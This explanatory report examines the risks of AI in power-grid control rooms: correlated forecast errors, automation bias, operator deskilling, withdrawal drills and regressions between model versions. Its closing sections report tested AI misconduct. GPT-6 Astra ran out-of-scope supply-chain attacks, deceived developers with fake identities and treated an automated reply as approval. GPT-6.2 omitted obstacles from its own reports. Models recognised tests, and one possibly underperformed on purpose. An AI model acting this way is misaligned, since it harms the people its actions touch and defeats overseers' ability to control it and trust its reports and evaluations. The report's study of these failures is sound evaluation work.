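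Suppose each utility's forecast is badly wrong on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, three neighbouring utilities would all have a bad forecast on the same day about once in a million days. If they use the same model and it fails in weather they all share, all three could have a bad forecast on one day in a hundred. Each utility would have good forecasts on 99% of days in either case, so none could discover the shared risk by studying only its own record, however long it was.

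The effect on reserves can be large. If n utilities each have a forecast with standard error σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the standard error of their combined forecast is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If ten utilities each have a forecast with a standard error of 600 megawatts, the standard error of their combined forecast is about 1,900 megawatts if the errors are independent, about 4,450 megawatts if the correlation is 0.5, and 6,000 megawatts if all the errors move together. Utilities that planned to help one another on the assumption of independence would have less than half the reserves they needed at a correlation of 0.5. Weather already causes some correlation between forecast errors, and a shared model could add to it.

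Buying from different vendors should help, but probably less than utilities hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A heatwave with unusual cloud cover could be difficult for every forecaster.

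Those experiments used conventional programs, so they don't show how strongly the errors of modern AI models are correlated. More recent evidence is indirect. In Xia's 2026 simulation, an AI and the program that checked it often made the same mistake because both relied on the same incorrect grid records. Two utilities with different models could also make the same mistake if they bought the same weather data. Shelby warned in 2026 about banks that all build on a few models, but didn't measure the risk. Tapia and colleagues leave failures with a common cause to future research.

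A supplier can also cause failures at many operators at once by updating a model they all use. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, many of them belonging to otherwise unconnected owners.

### Observations that would settle the question

Utilities could learn much more from limited use if they counted separate storms, heatwaves and major equipment failures, not just the total number of recommendations. Ten utilities in different regions that each faced three major storms a year would together have records of 30 storms after one year, provided they all kept the same model version. If the AI caused no harm in any of them, the upper bound on the risk of harm would be about 10% per storm. Ten years of such records would lower it to about 1%. A utility that could accept a 10% risk per storm, because staff check every recommendation,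 could expand its use of the AI much sooner than one that wanted the AI to act alone.

Engineers should save each of the AI's recommendations as it was before anyone corrected it. They could then test it in a model of the network to see whether the grid would have survived the next failure. If the uncorrected recommendations were as safe as the dispatchers' decisions under the same conditions, that would be much better evidence for wider use than a year without blackouts.

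To measure correlated failure, utilities need to compare the hours in which their forecasts were badly wrong. If two utilities each have serious errors in 1% of hours, chance alone would produce about one shared hour a year. Twenty shared hours would suggest a common cause. If pairs of utilities using the same model shared many more such hours than similar pairs using different models, the model would probably be the cause, because weather alone would affect both kinds of pair.

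RAND's concern about interaction needs a different test. A utility could install AI controllers in its districts in random order and count voltage disturbances as the number of controllers grew. If doubling the number of controllers roughly doubled the disturbances, the controllers would probably be causing them independently, and a small trial would be a fair guide to a large rollout. If it quadrupled them, the controllers would probably be disturbing one another, and the small trial would have understated the danger.

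## Can people still run the grid when the AI fails or is withdrawn?

Plans for AI in control rooms usually name people as the fallback. A dispatcher could fail in that role for three reasons. While the AI is running, automation bias may lead the dispatcher to accept a bad recommendation because most earlier ones were good. When the AI stops, a dispatcher who has only been watching may not know what state the network is in. And a dispatcher who hasn't worked out a switching plan unaided for two years may have lost the skill. Each problem needs a different remedy. A dispatcher who has lost track of the network may need twenty minutes and a good display, while rebuilding a lost skill may take months of practice.

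### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described all three problems long before modern AI. She observed that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with whatever they can't automate. Operators must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant as well, so they need more skill than usual, even though they have practised less for months.

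Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Staff also can't reliably check a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. On a grid, this is more of a problem for 200 voltage adjustments a day, whose reasons staff can't reconstruct, than for load forecasts, which they can soon check against the actual load.

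Bainbridge drew on experience in process plants and cockpits, and supported the paper's argument with examples rather than an experiment. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument.

### How checking turns into agreeing

A control-room tool now in development could reduce an operator's check to a single keystroke. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes an alarm assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL. Operators can face 1,000 alarms an hour. The assistant interprets them and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to re-run a power-flow study or redispatch generation. The operator answers both questions in the same way, although re-running a study is harmless and redispatching changes the output of power stations. Out of habit, an operator may approve a redispatch without opening the display that would show whether it makes sense.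 NERC warns that people assume an AI reasons as they do. This adds to the concern, because an operator who assumes it will expect the AI to have noticed whatever a colleague would. Kroposki reports no trial with operators, so it is not known how often this would happen.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives some idea of the size of the effect. They had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

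Dispatchers have far more training than those students, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well dispatchers would do. But they show why a human check can't be relied on to catch an AI's mistakes. If a tool gave 200 recommendations a day with 99% accuracy, it would make an average of two mistakes a day. If dispatchers caught only 35% of them, as the students did, they would miss more than one a day on average.

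### Losing track while the system acts

An experienced operator's mental picture of the plant consists mostly of predictions and partly formed decisions rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

After losing a line, grid operators have about thirty minutes to prepare the network for a second failure. Suppose an AI has been deciding all afternoon how much each plant generates, and then a line trips and the AI stops. If the dispatcher needs twenty minutes to find out which lines are out for maintenance and why the AI moved output from one plant to another, only about ten minutes remain to choose and carry out a plan.

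Automation can also hide a problem until it is hard to correct. An AI might keep the voltage at the end of a weakening line normal by raising a regulator one step at a time. The dispatcher sees a normal voltage all afternoon, then a sudden fall once the regulator has no steps left. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends and to fail obviously, without the graceful degradation that engineers often admire.

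Experiments on awareness have had mixed results. In studies that Bainbridge summarises without giving sample sizes, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned in more depth, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

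By analogy, an AI that handles routine maintenance requests during a storm could help a dispatcher keep track of what is happening, while an AI that handles the storm itself could make that harder. Kroposki wants more automation "especially in emergency condition", because that is when operators most need help. He is probably right about the need, but an AI failure during an emergency would also leave the dispatcher with the most to catch up on. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

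### The flying skills that pilots kept

Airline pilots are the obvious group to check for lost skills, since automation has flown most of their route for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, including stretches with the autopilot and flight director off. The Flight Safety Foundation's table of the results gives the share of tasks in which pilots made at least one significant error, such as straying from the right speed, altitude or course.

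Pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had lost proficiency in skills such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks.

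The study does not establish that the pilots lost these skills. Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, so some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. The sample of sixteen pilots was also small. But the finding that hand-eye skills held up better than cognitive skills agrees with older research. NASA slides on the same work conclude more generally that well-learned hand-eye skills last, while recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice.

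The difference between hand-eye skill and reasoning is a concern for control rooms, because hardly any of a dispatcher's work is hand-eye skill. Deciding which generator to turn down to relieve an overloaded line takes the kind of reasoning that pilots found hard.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct recent evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

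| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

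The study still can't prove that the doctors lost skill, because nobody knows what they would have found in those months if the centres had never introduced the AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could explain the decline. The patients may have differed too. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the centres recorded, and they recorded no reason for more than a third of the examinations. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those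 rates had been high partly by luck.

The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, examinations with AI should have found at least as many adenomas as the doctors had found before. These examinations found slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. A change that affected every examination, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, would explain this more easily than a loss of unaided skill.

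Disuse is an especially poor explanation for the decline, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in those three months. If AI caused the decline, it more likely did so by changing how carefully they looked. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

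Later evidence, however, suggests that doctors can keep their skills after AI is withdrawn. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

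This result doesn't rule out a decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed. The trial also ran from 2021 to 2025, long enough that the beginners' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study of 4,712 patients at one centre with AI in half its rooms, also found no decline in unaided detection, but growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

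Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, people may look less carefully while they are used to the aid and recover after it is gone. A temporary decline would be less worrying in a hospital than in a control room, where the first hour after a withdrawal may matter most. A problem that lasted a day could easily go unnoticed in an average over a hundred later examinations.

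### Ohio in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015

A 2003 power failure that didn't involve AI shows how much depends on whether staff know that a tool has failed. At 14:14 on 14 August, a programming fault stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators received no warning that it had stopped, and the lack of new alarms looked normal. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. People at other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted reports that didn't match their screens. The company's computer staff restarted failed servers without making clear to the control room that the alarms had stopped.

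Shortly after 16:05 the failure spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. US and Canadian investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout. After the alarms failed, the operators had almost two hours in which they could have disconnected the load, but they didn't know they needed to.

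On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. The failure was obvious, and operators at one company watched the cursor move by itself. The attackers had also disabled the devices that let control rooms close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored supply within about six hours, but the companies worked without full remote control for months afterward.

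The comparison is rough, because the Ukrainian companies ran local networks and FirstEnergy ran part of a huge interconnected one. Closing a breaker by hand is also much simpler than deciding how to keep a stressed transmission network stable. Still, the Ukrainian crews knew the system had failed, their equipment had manual controls, and enough people knew how to use them. An operator can check for all three conditions in advance. A utility that had cut its field crews because remote control worked well would have taken longer to restore power.

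Everyone knows at once when a vendor withdraws a model. But dispatchers may not notice when an assistant keeps giving fluent answers from a data feed that froze an hour ago, just as FirstEnergy's operators did not realize in 2003 that their alarm system had failed.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

**Drills without the AI** are the most natural way for a control room to preserve skills that AI might erode, since operators already train on simulators. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes exercises with operators from four utilities in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A trainer paused occasionally to ask what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The scores alone didn't capture the operators' thinking, because operators moved quickly from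 understanding a situation to planning a response. Managing alarms was difficult, and rotating between workstations made it harder. These exercises provide a way to measure performance, but Fallon reports none in which operators lost an AI tool partway through, so they don't show whether drills preserve those skills.

The idea of **manual shifts** goes back to Bainbridge, who suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. Nobody has tested regular manual periods in a control room. Doctors at the Polish centres alternated between days with and without AI, which came close to an accidental test. If AI did cause the decline there, alternating days didn't prevent it. In the three-year study, where only half the rooms had AI, unaided detection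 didn't fall. A rota may preserve skill but still leave people less alert on the days when they work without AI.

**Asking for the person's own judgement first** has better experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before they accepted the advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. In a control room the extra step takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

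Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice might also ease the social pressure to agree with it. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, pointed out that someone who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem safer. A judgement recorded beforehand would at least show that the operator had reasons. The method suits a maintenance request due tomorrow much better than an alarm flood, and it gives operators practice only if they make a serious attempt.

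**Better displays** can help operators catch up faster, and a clear signal that the alarms had stopped would have helped FirstEnergy. But a display that is ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn about a plant if a display presented it so well that they never had to think. She was speculating, but the possibility is a good reason to test a new display with the AI switched off as well as on. She thought it sensible to keep the most important readings on displays that don't depend on the computer.

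### What a withdrawal drill would have to measure

If the AI is switched off under easy conditions and nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence that people can run the grid without it. The drill has to include hard conditions, so a simulator is the right place to start. It also needs a comparison that can distinguish between the possible causes of poor performance.

| Possible problem | What happens in the simulator | Whom to compare |
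|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The AI gives a wrong recommendation during a busy hour | Crews who face the same hour without any recommendation |
| Loss of awareness | The AI stops halfway through an emergency | Crews who handle the same emergency without AI from the start |
| Loss of skill | The shift begins without AI, after a full briefing | The same crews' scores from before the AI arrived |

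Suppose that in a training exercise, crews who work unaided from the start take 18 minutes after losing a line to make the network safe against another failure, while crews whose AI stops halfway through take 33. If the trainers assigned the crews at random, both groups should have similar skills, so the second group probably took 15 minutes longer because they had lost track of the situation. A summary screen showing the AI's recent actions might shorten the delay, but more skills training would do little.

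The trainers should record how long a crew takes to notice that the AI has failed, so some drills should be unannounced. In some of these, the AI should keep giving plausible answers based on old data. The trainers should then record when the crew can again correctly describe the state of the network, how many minutes the network spends unable to survive another failure, and how much load the crew disconnects unnecessarily. A crew should not pass if it keeps every customer supplied by leaving the network in a state where one more fault would cause a collapse.

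Fallon describes measures that could show where a crew went wrong. The laboratory plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. One score covers content:

correct steps / (correct steps + extra steps + missed steps)

The other score measures order. It is the largest number of shared steps that appear in the right order, even with gaps between them, divided by the total number of shared steps. Suppose the best sequence is alarm summary, network diagram, generation, voltage, power flow. An operator opens the alarm summary, generation, the network diagram and the weather. Three steps are correct, one is extra and two are missing, so the content score is 3/6, or 50%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so the order score is 67%. These scores work only when trainers know the best sequence. In an unfamiliar emergency, an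 operator with a low score may have found a better route, so the condition of the network should count for more.

Preparing for a long withdrawal requires a separate drill. If a vendor stops providing a model, staff may have to work without it for weeks, and by the second day, whether enough people remain to do the work matters more than lost awareness. The drill should run for several full shifts, with staff counting the backlog at the end of each.

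Even if 20 crews each go through one drill and all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A control room could therefore pass every drill in 2027 and fail in 2040. To detect this decline early, it would have to test recent recruits separately from veterans and record how its staff perform before the AI arrives, since later drills can't recover that baseline.

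## Why tests of one model version do not settle the next

Withdrawal drills, simulations and six months of shadow running all test a crew working with one model version. If the vendor replaces the model a month later, the results apply to the new version only in cases where it behaves like the old one, and usually nobody knows which cases those are. New versions are often better on average, but even a more accurate one can make errors in cases the old version handled well, including some that operators no longer check.

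### How an update changes behaviour that nobody meant to change

Engineers can often change one function in ordinary software and leave the rest alone. They can't do this with a trained model, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Take a tiny forecasting model that predicts load in megawatts as

20,000 + w × |T − 18|

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and w is the only weight the model learns, at first 300. It forecasts 25,400 megawatts both for a freezing day at 0 degrees and for a hot day at 36, and both forecasts are right. Many homes then install electric heating, and the load on a freezing day rises to 27,200 megawatts. Staff retrain the model on the latest winter, w becomes 400, and the winter forecast is right again. But the forecast for the hot day has also risen to 27,200, which is 1,800 megawatts too high, although nothing about summer has changed.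 With one weight, an engineer would spot this at once. With millions of weights, nobody knows in advance which answers will move together.

For the same reason, a model can forget what it learned earlier if the new training data leave it out. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small classifier that learns pairs of categories one after another. After ordinary training on the later pairs, it no longer recognises the earlier ones. A grid model fine-tuned on three mild winters could get worse at ice storms in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning can quickly erode a language model's safeguards, even when the people doing it mean no harm.

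Retraining can change a model's behaviour even when the new data cover everything the old data did. Many different sets of weights score equally well on a test, and chance partly determines which set training produces. If every cold spell in a utility's records was also cloudy, one version may learn to predict high load from the cold and the next from the cloud. The two would score alike on those records, but in a cold, clear week the second would forecast too little load. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found this effect in eye-disease models that differed only in their random starting points. The models performed alike on ordinary test images but differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

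With language models, an unchanged instruction can also produce different behavior in a new version. If an operator tells an assistant to flag maintenance requests that affect "major" lines, the old version might flag requests for all lines above 230 kilovolts, while the new one flags only those for 500-kilovolt lines. Or the new version might estimate a power flow itself where the old one used the engineering program.

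GPT-4, a model that OpenAI hosts, became less accurate at identifying prime numbers between versions, falling from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June (Cacioli, 2026, *Beyond the Mean*). Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who measured the drop, attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

### Fixed errors and new errors

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the idea to 2021 work on image classifiers by Sijie Yan and colleagues, which other researchers extended to language the same year.

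Engineers might run two versions of an assistant on the same 10,000 past maintenance requests and find that the old version gets 97% right and the new one 98%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,600 | 100 | 9,700 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 200 errors and introduced 100, so the negative flip rate is 1%, and half of the new version's errors are ones that staff never saw the old version make. The two accuracy figures are not enough to work this out, because a rise from 97% to 98% is compatible with any number of new errors from 0 to 200. Engineers can count the new errors only by running both versions on the same requests.

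They also need to know which requests the new errors affect. If the 100 new errors covered every storm request in the sample, the assistant would have become useless in storms even though its overall accuracy improved.

### New errors where staff have stopped checking

A person who works with an AI for a year learns when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps accepting its advice about them.

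Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a web game in which paid online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin. Accepting all of Marvin's advice therefore earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

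Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail just on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects where workers had learned to trust Marvin. These workers did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn again when Marvin failed.

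The same thing could happen with the 10,000 maintenance requests. Suppose the old version made all 300 of its errors on requests to connect new equipment. Staff know this, so they check those requests closely and catch 90% of the errors, but they only glance at the rest and catch 10%. With the old version, they missed 30 errors. The new version makes 100 errors on requests to connect new equipment, of which staff miss 10, and 100 on other requests, of which they miss 90. The AI makes a third fewer errors, but the number staff miss rises from 30 to 100. At these catch rates, 23 errors on other requests would have been enough for staff to miss more errors than before.

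The catch rates are invented, and a game with coloured shapes is very different from control-room work. The problem could be worse for dispatchers. Players saw after every round whether Marvin had been right, but a wrongly approved maintenance job usually causes no outage, so staff may take much longer to notice where a new version fails. A utility can warn its staff only about the errors it has already found in an update.

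Ordinary training does nothing to prevent new errors of this kind, because the usual training objective compares the model's answers with the correct ones, regardless of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on data from 200 hospital patients to predict deaths, then a second on data from 5,000. The second was clearly better overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right. Across other tasks and model types, the figure ranged from 53% to 76%. These examples are extreme, since a model trained on 200 patients is crude and a vendor would rarely replace a model with one so different.

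### How often language models lose right answers

Newer measurements show that language models also fail on many questions that their previous versions answered correctly. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of four families of fairly small, openly available models on exam questions, mathematics and programming. They count negative flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, not of all cases, so their percentages are higher than they would be under the definition above.

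| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice exam questions | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice exam questions | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics | +4.8 points | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
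| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs | +18.3 points | 67 | 17 (25.4%) |

In the first row, out of 3,000 questions, the new version missed 365 that the old one had answered correctly and gained about 428 that the old one had missed. The published accuracy would have shown only the net gain of 63. The second row is more encouraging for grid operators. Qwen2.5 already solved about nine in ten of the school problems, and its successor failed on few of those. An update may disrupt an assistant less if it already does its job very well. But even a 2.6% loss would mean about five new wrong answers a day from a tool that had been giving 200 right ones.

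Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because Sheng and Lu asked each question only once. To reduce the effect of luck, Cacioli asked 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but while 306 questions showed a reliable improvement, 254 showed a reliable decline. Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is lenient, but most of the changes were far above it. Typically, one version answered the question correctly almost every time and the other almost never. Qwen3 did better in economics, physics and psychology and worse in law. In a similar comparison of two Llama versions, physics declined instead, so the subjects that get worse can differ from one upgrade to another.

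Asking each question only once is also a poor way to check an update. In the Llama comparison, it missed 42% of the changes that repeated questions revealed, and a quarter of the changes it did flag were not reliable. Reviewers cannot simply focus on the cases where the old version was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that the old version's confidence was fairly good at predicting which answers would be lost on multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on one of the programming tests.

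Both studies used small models that answered without an extended reasoning step, and neither included grid work. The rates could be much lower for the large models that vendors sell today. But the studies show that a small change in average accuracy can hide much larger changes in both directions, so a utility has to measure those changes on its own cases.

### Thirty thousand harmless uses across three versions

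A change of version also costs the utility much of the evidence that it has gathered from experience. A tool that makes 500 recommendations a week takes 60 weeks to make 30,000. If none of them does harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the vendor replaces the model every 26 weeks, however, no version ever gets beyond 13,000 uses. After 60 weeks the record looks like this:

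| Version | Weeks in use | Harmless recommendations | Upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 26 | 13,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Second | 27 to 52 | 13,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Third | 53 to 60 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

Of the 30,000 recommendations the vendor's product has made without harm, only 4,000 came from the version dispatchers are now using. If ten utilities pooled their records of the same version, they would reach 30,000 in six weeks, but they still couldn't learn how a version introduced in April and replaced in October would behave in winter.

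Starting again from zero is too strict, because some of the old evidence still applies. Wherever the two versions would recommend the same thing, the new one is exactly as safe as the old one. So, for the same mix of cases,

harm rate of new version ≤ harm rate of old version + share of cases where they differ

If the first version's bound is 1 in 4,300 and its successor gives a different recommendation in 1% of cases, the successor's bound is only about 1 in 98. If they differ in one case in 10,000, it is about 1 in 3,000. Many of the different recommendations would be improvements, and most of the others would do no harm, so the real rate is probably far below 1 in 98. But the old record can't show that, because it contains no results for the recommendations that changed.

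How much a utility loses when it changes model versions depends on where its evidence came from. For a forecaster like ERCOT's, tests on stored data can quickly replace most of the lost evidence. Evidence about how dispatchers react to an assistant's advice comes only from dispatchers working with the assistant, and it takes as long to collect for the new version as it did for the old one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe that a safety-critical user without a prior guarantee would have to evaluate each new version completely, which is often impractical because of cost, delay or lack of access to the training data.

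### A successor that attacked more often in tests

Updates can also make a model worse at staying within its instructions. On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models. The tests measured how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, on targets outside the scope of its task. The results appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026):

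| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |

Everything took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

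The comparison between the models is more informative than the 29.2% figure. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed its unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the set-up may have encouraged attacks. Part of the increase may also reflect greater skill, because the percentages count only completed attacks, and a less capable model might try and fail. Greater skill would still matter to users, since an attempt that failed with one version could succeed with the next.

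OpenAI reached the opposite overall conclusion about the same update. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra acts more as its developers intend, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Yet Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords. Both results could be right. The update may have made the model safer in everyday programming and more dangerous in an open-ended security task, just as an update can fix errors in calm weather and add errors in storms. A customer who saw only one of the two tests would wrongly predict the result of the other.

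In September 2026, Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models. These accounts are second-hand, but they describe a company that tested a new version separately and acted on the result.

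A later release, GPT-6.2 Astra, also had mixed results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was worse at resisting some attempts to bypass its safeguards, a weakness OpenAI partly corrected. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In a control room, it could propose a switching plan without mentioning a failed power-flow study.

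All of these models are general-purpose agents, and none of the tests involved grid software. A small load forecaster can't attack anything, but the results matter for assistants that vendors build on such models, especially those with permission to make changes. They also show that tests for old failures can miss new ones. OpenAI tests Astra against safeguard bypasses it found in previous rounds, and AISI built its evaluation partly on information from past incidents. AISI says that finding failures that no earlier model has shown is still an "urgent and open technical question".

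### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. The rate of bad behaviour that testers measure is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ is the rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r₂ is the rate in the others. In real use, if the model takes the situation to be real, the rate is r₂.

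Comparing two model versions on the same tests can mislead if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both versions misbehave in 5% of the runs they take to be real and never in runs they recognise as tests. The old version recognises 40% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3%. The new one recognises 80%, so its measured rate is 1%. The new version appears three times as safe, although the two behave identically in real use.

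Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high level of reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment results show, and found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover only awareness that testers could detect. Thezvi believes that Astra often recognises tests without any visible sign, and suspects that GPT-6.2 did less well than it could have on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, though the results are mixed and this is only one interpretation of them.

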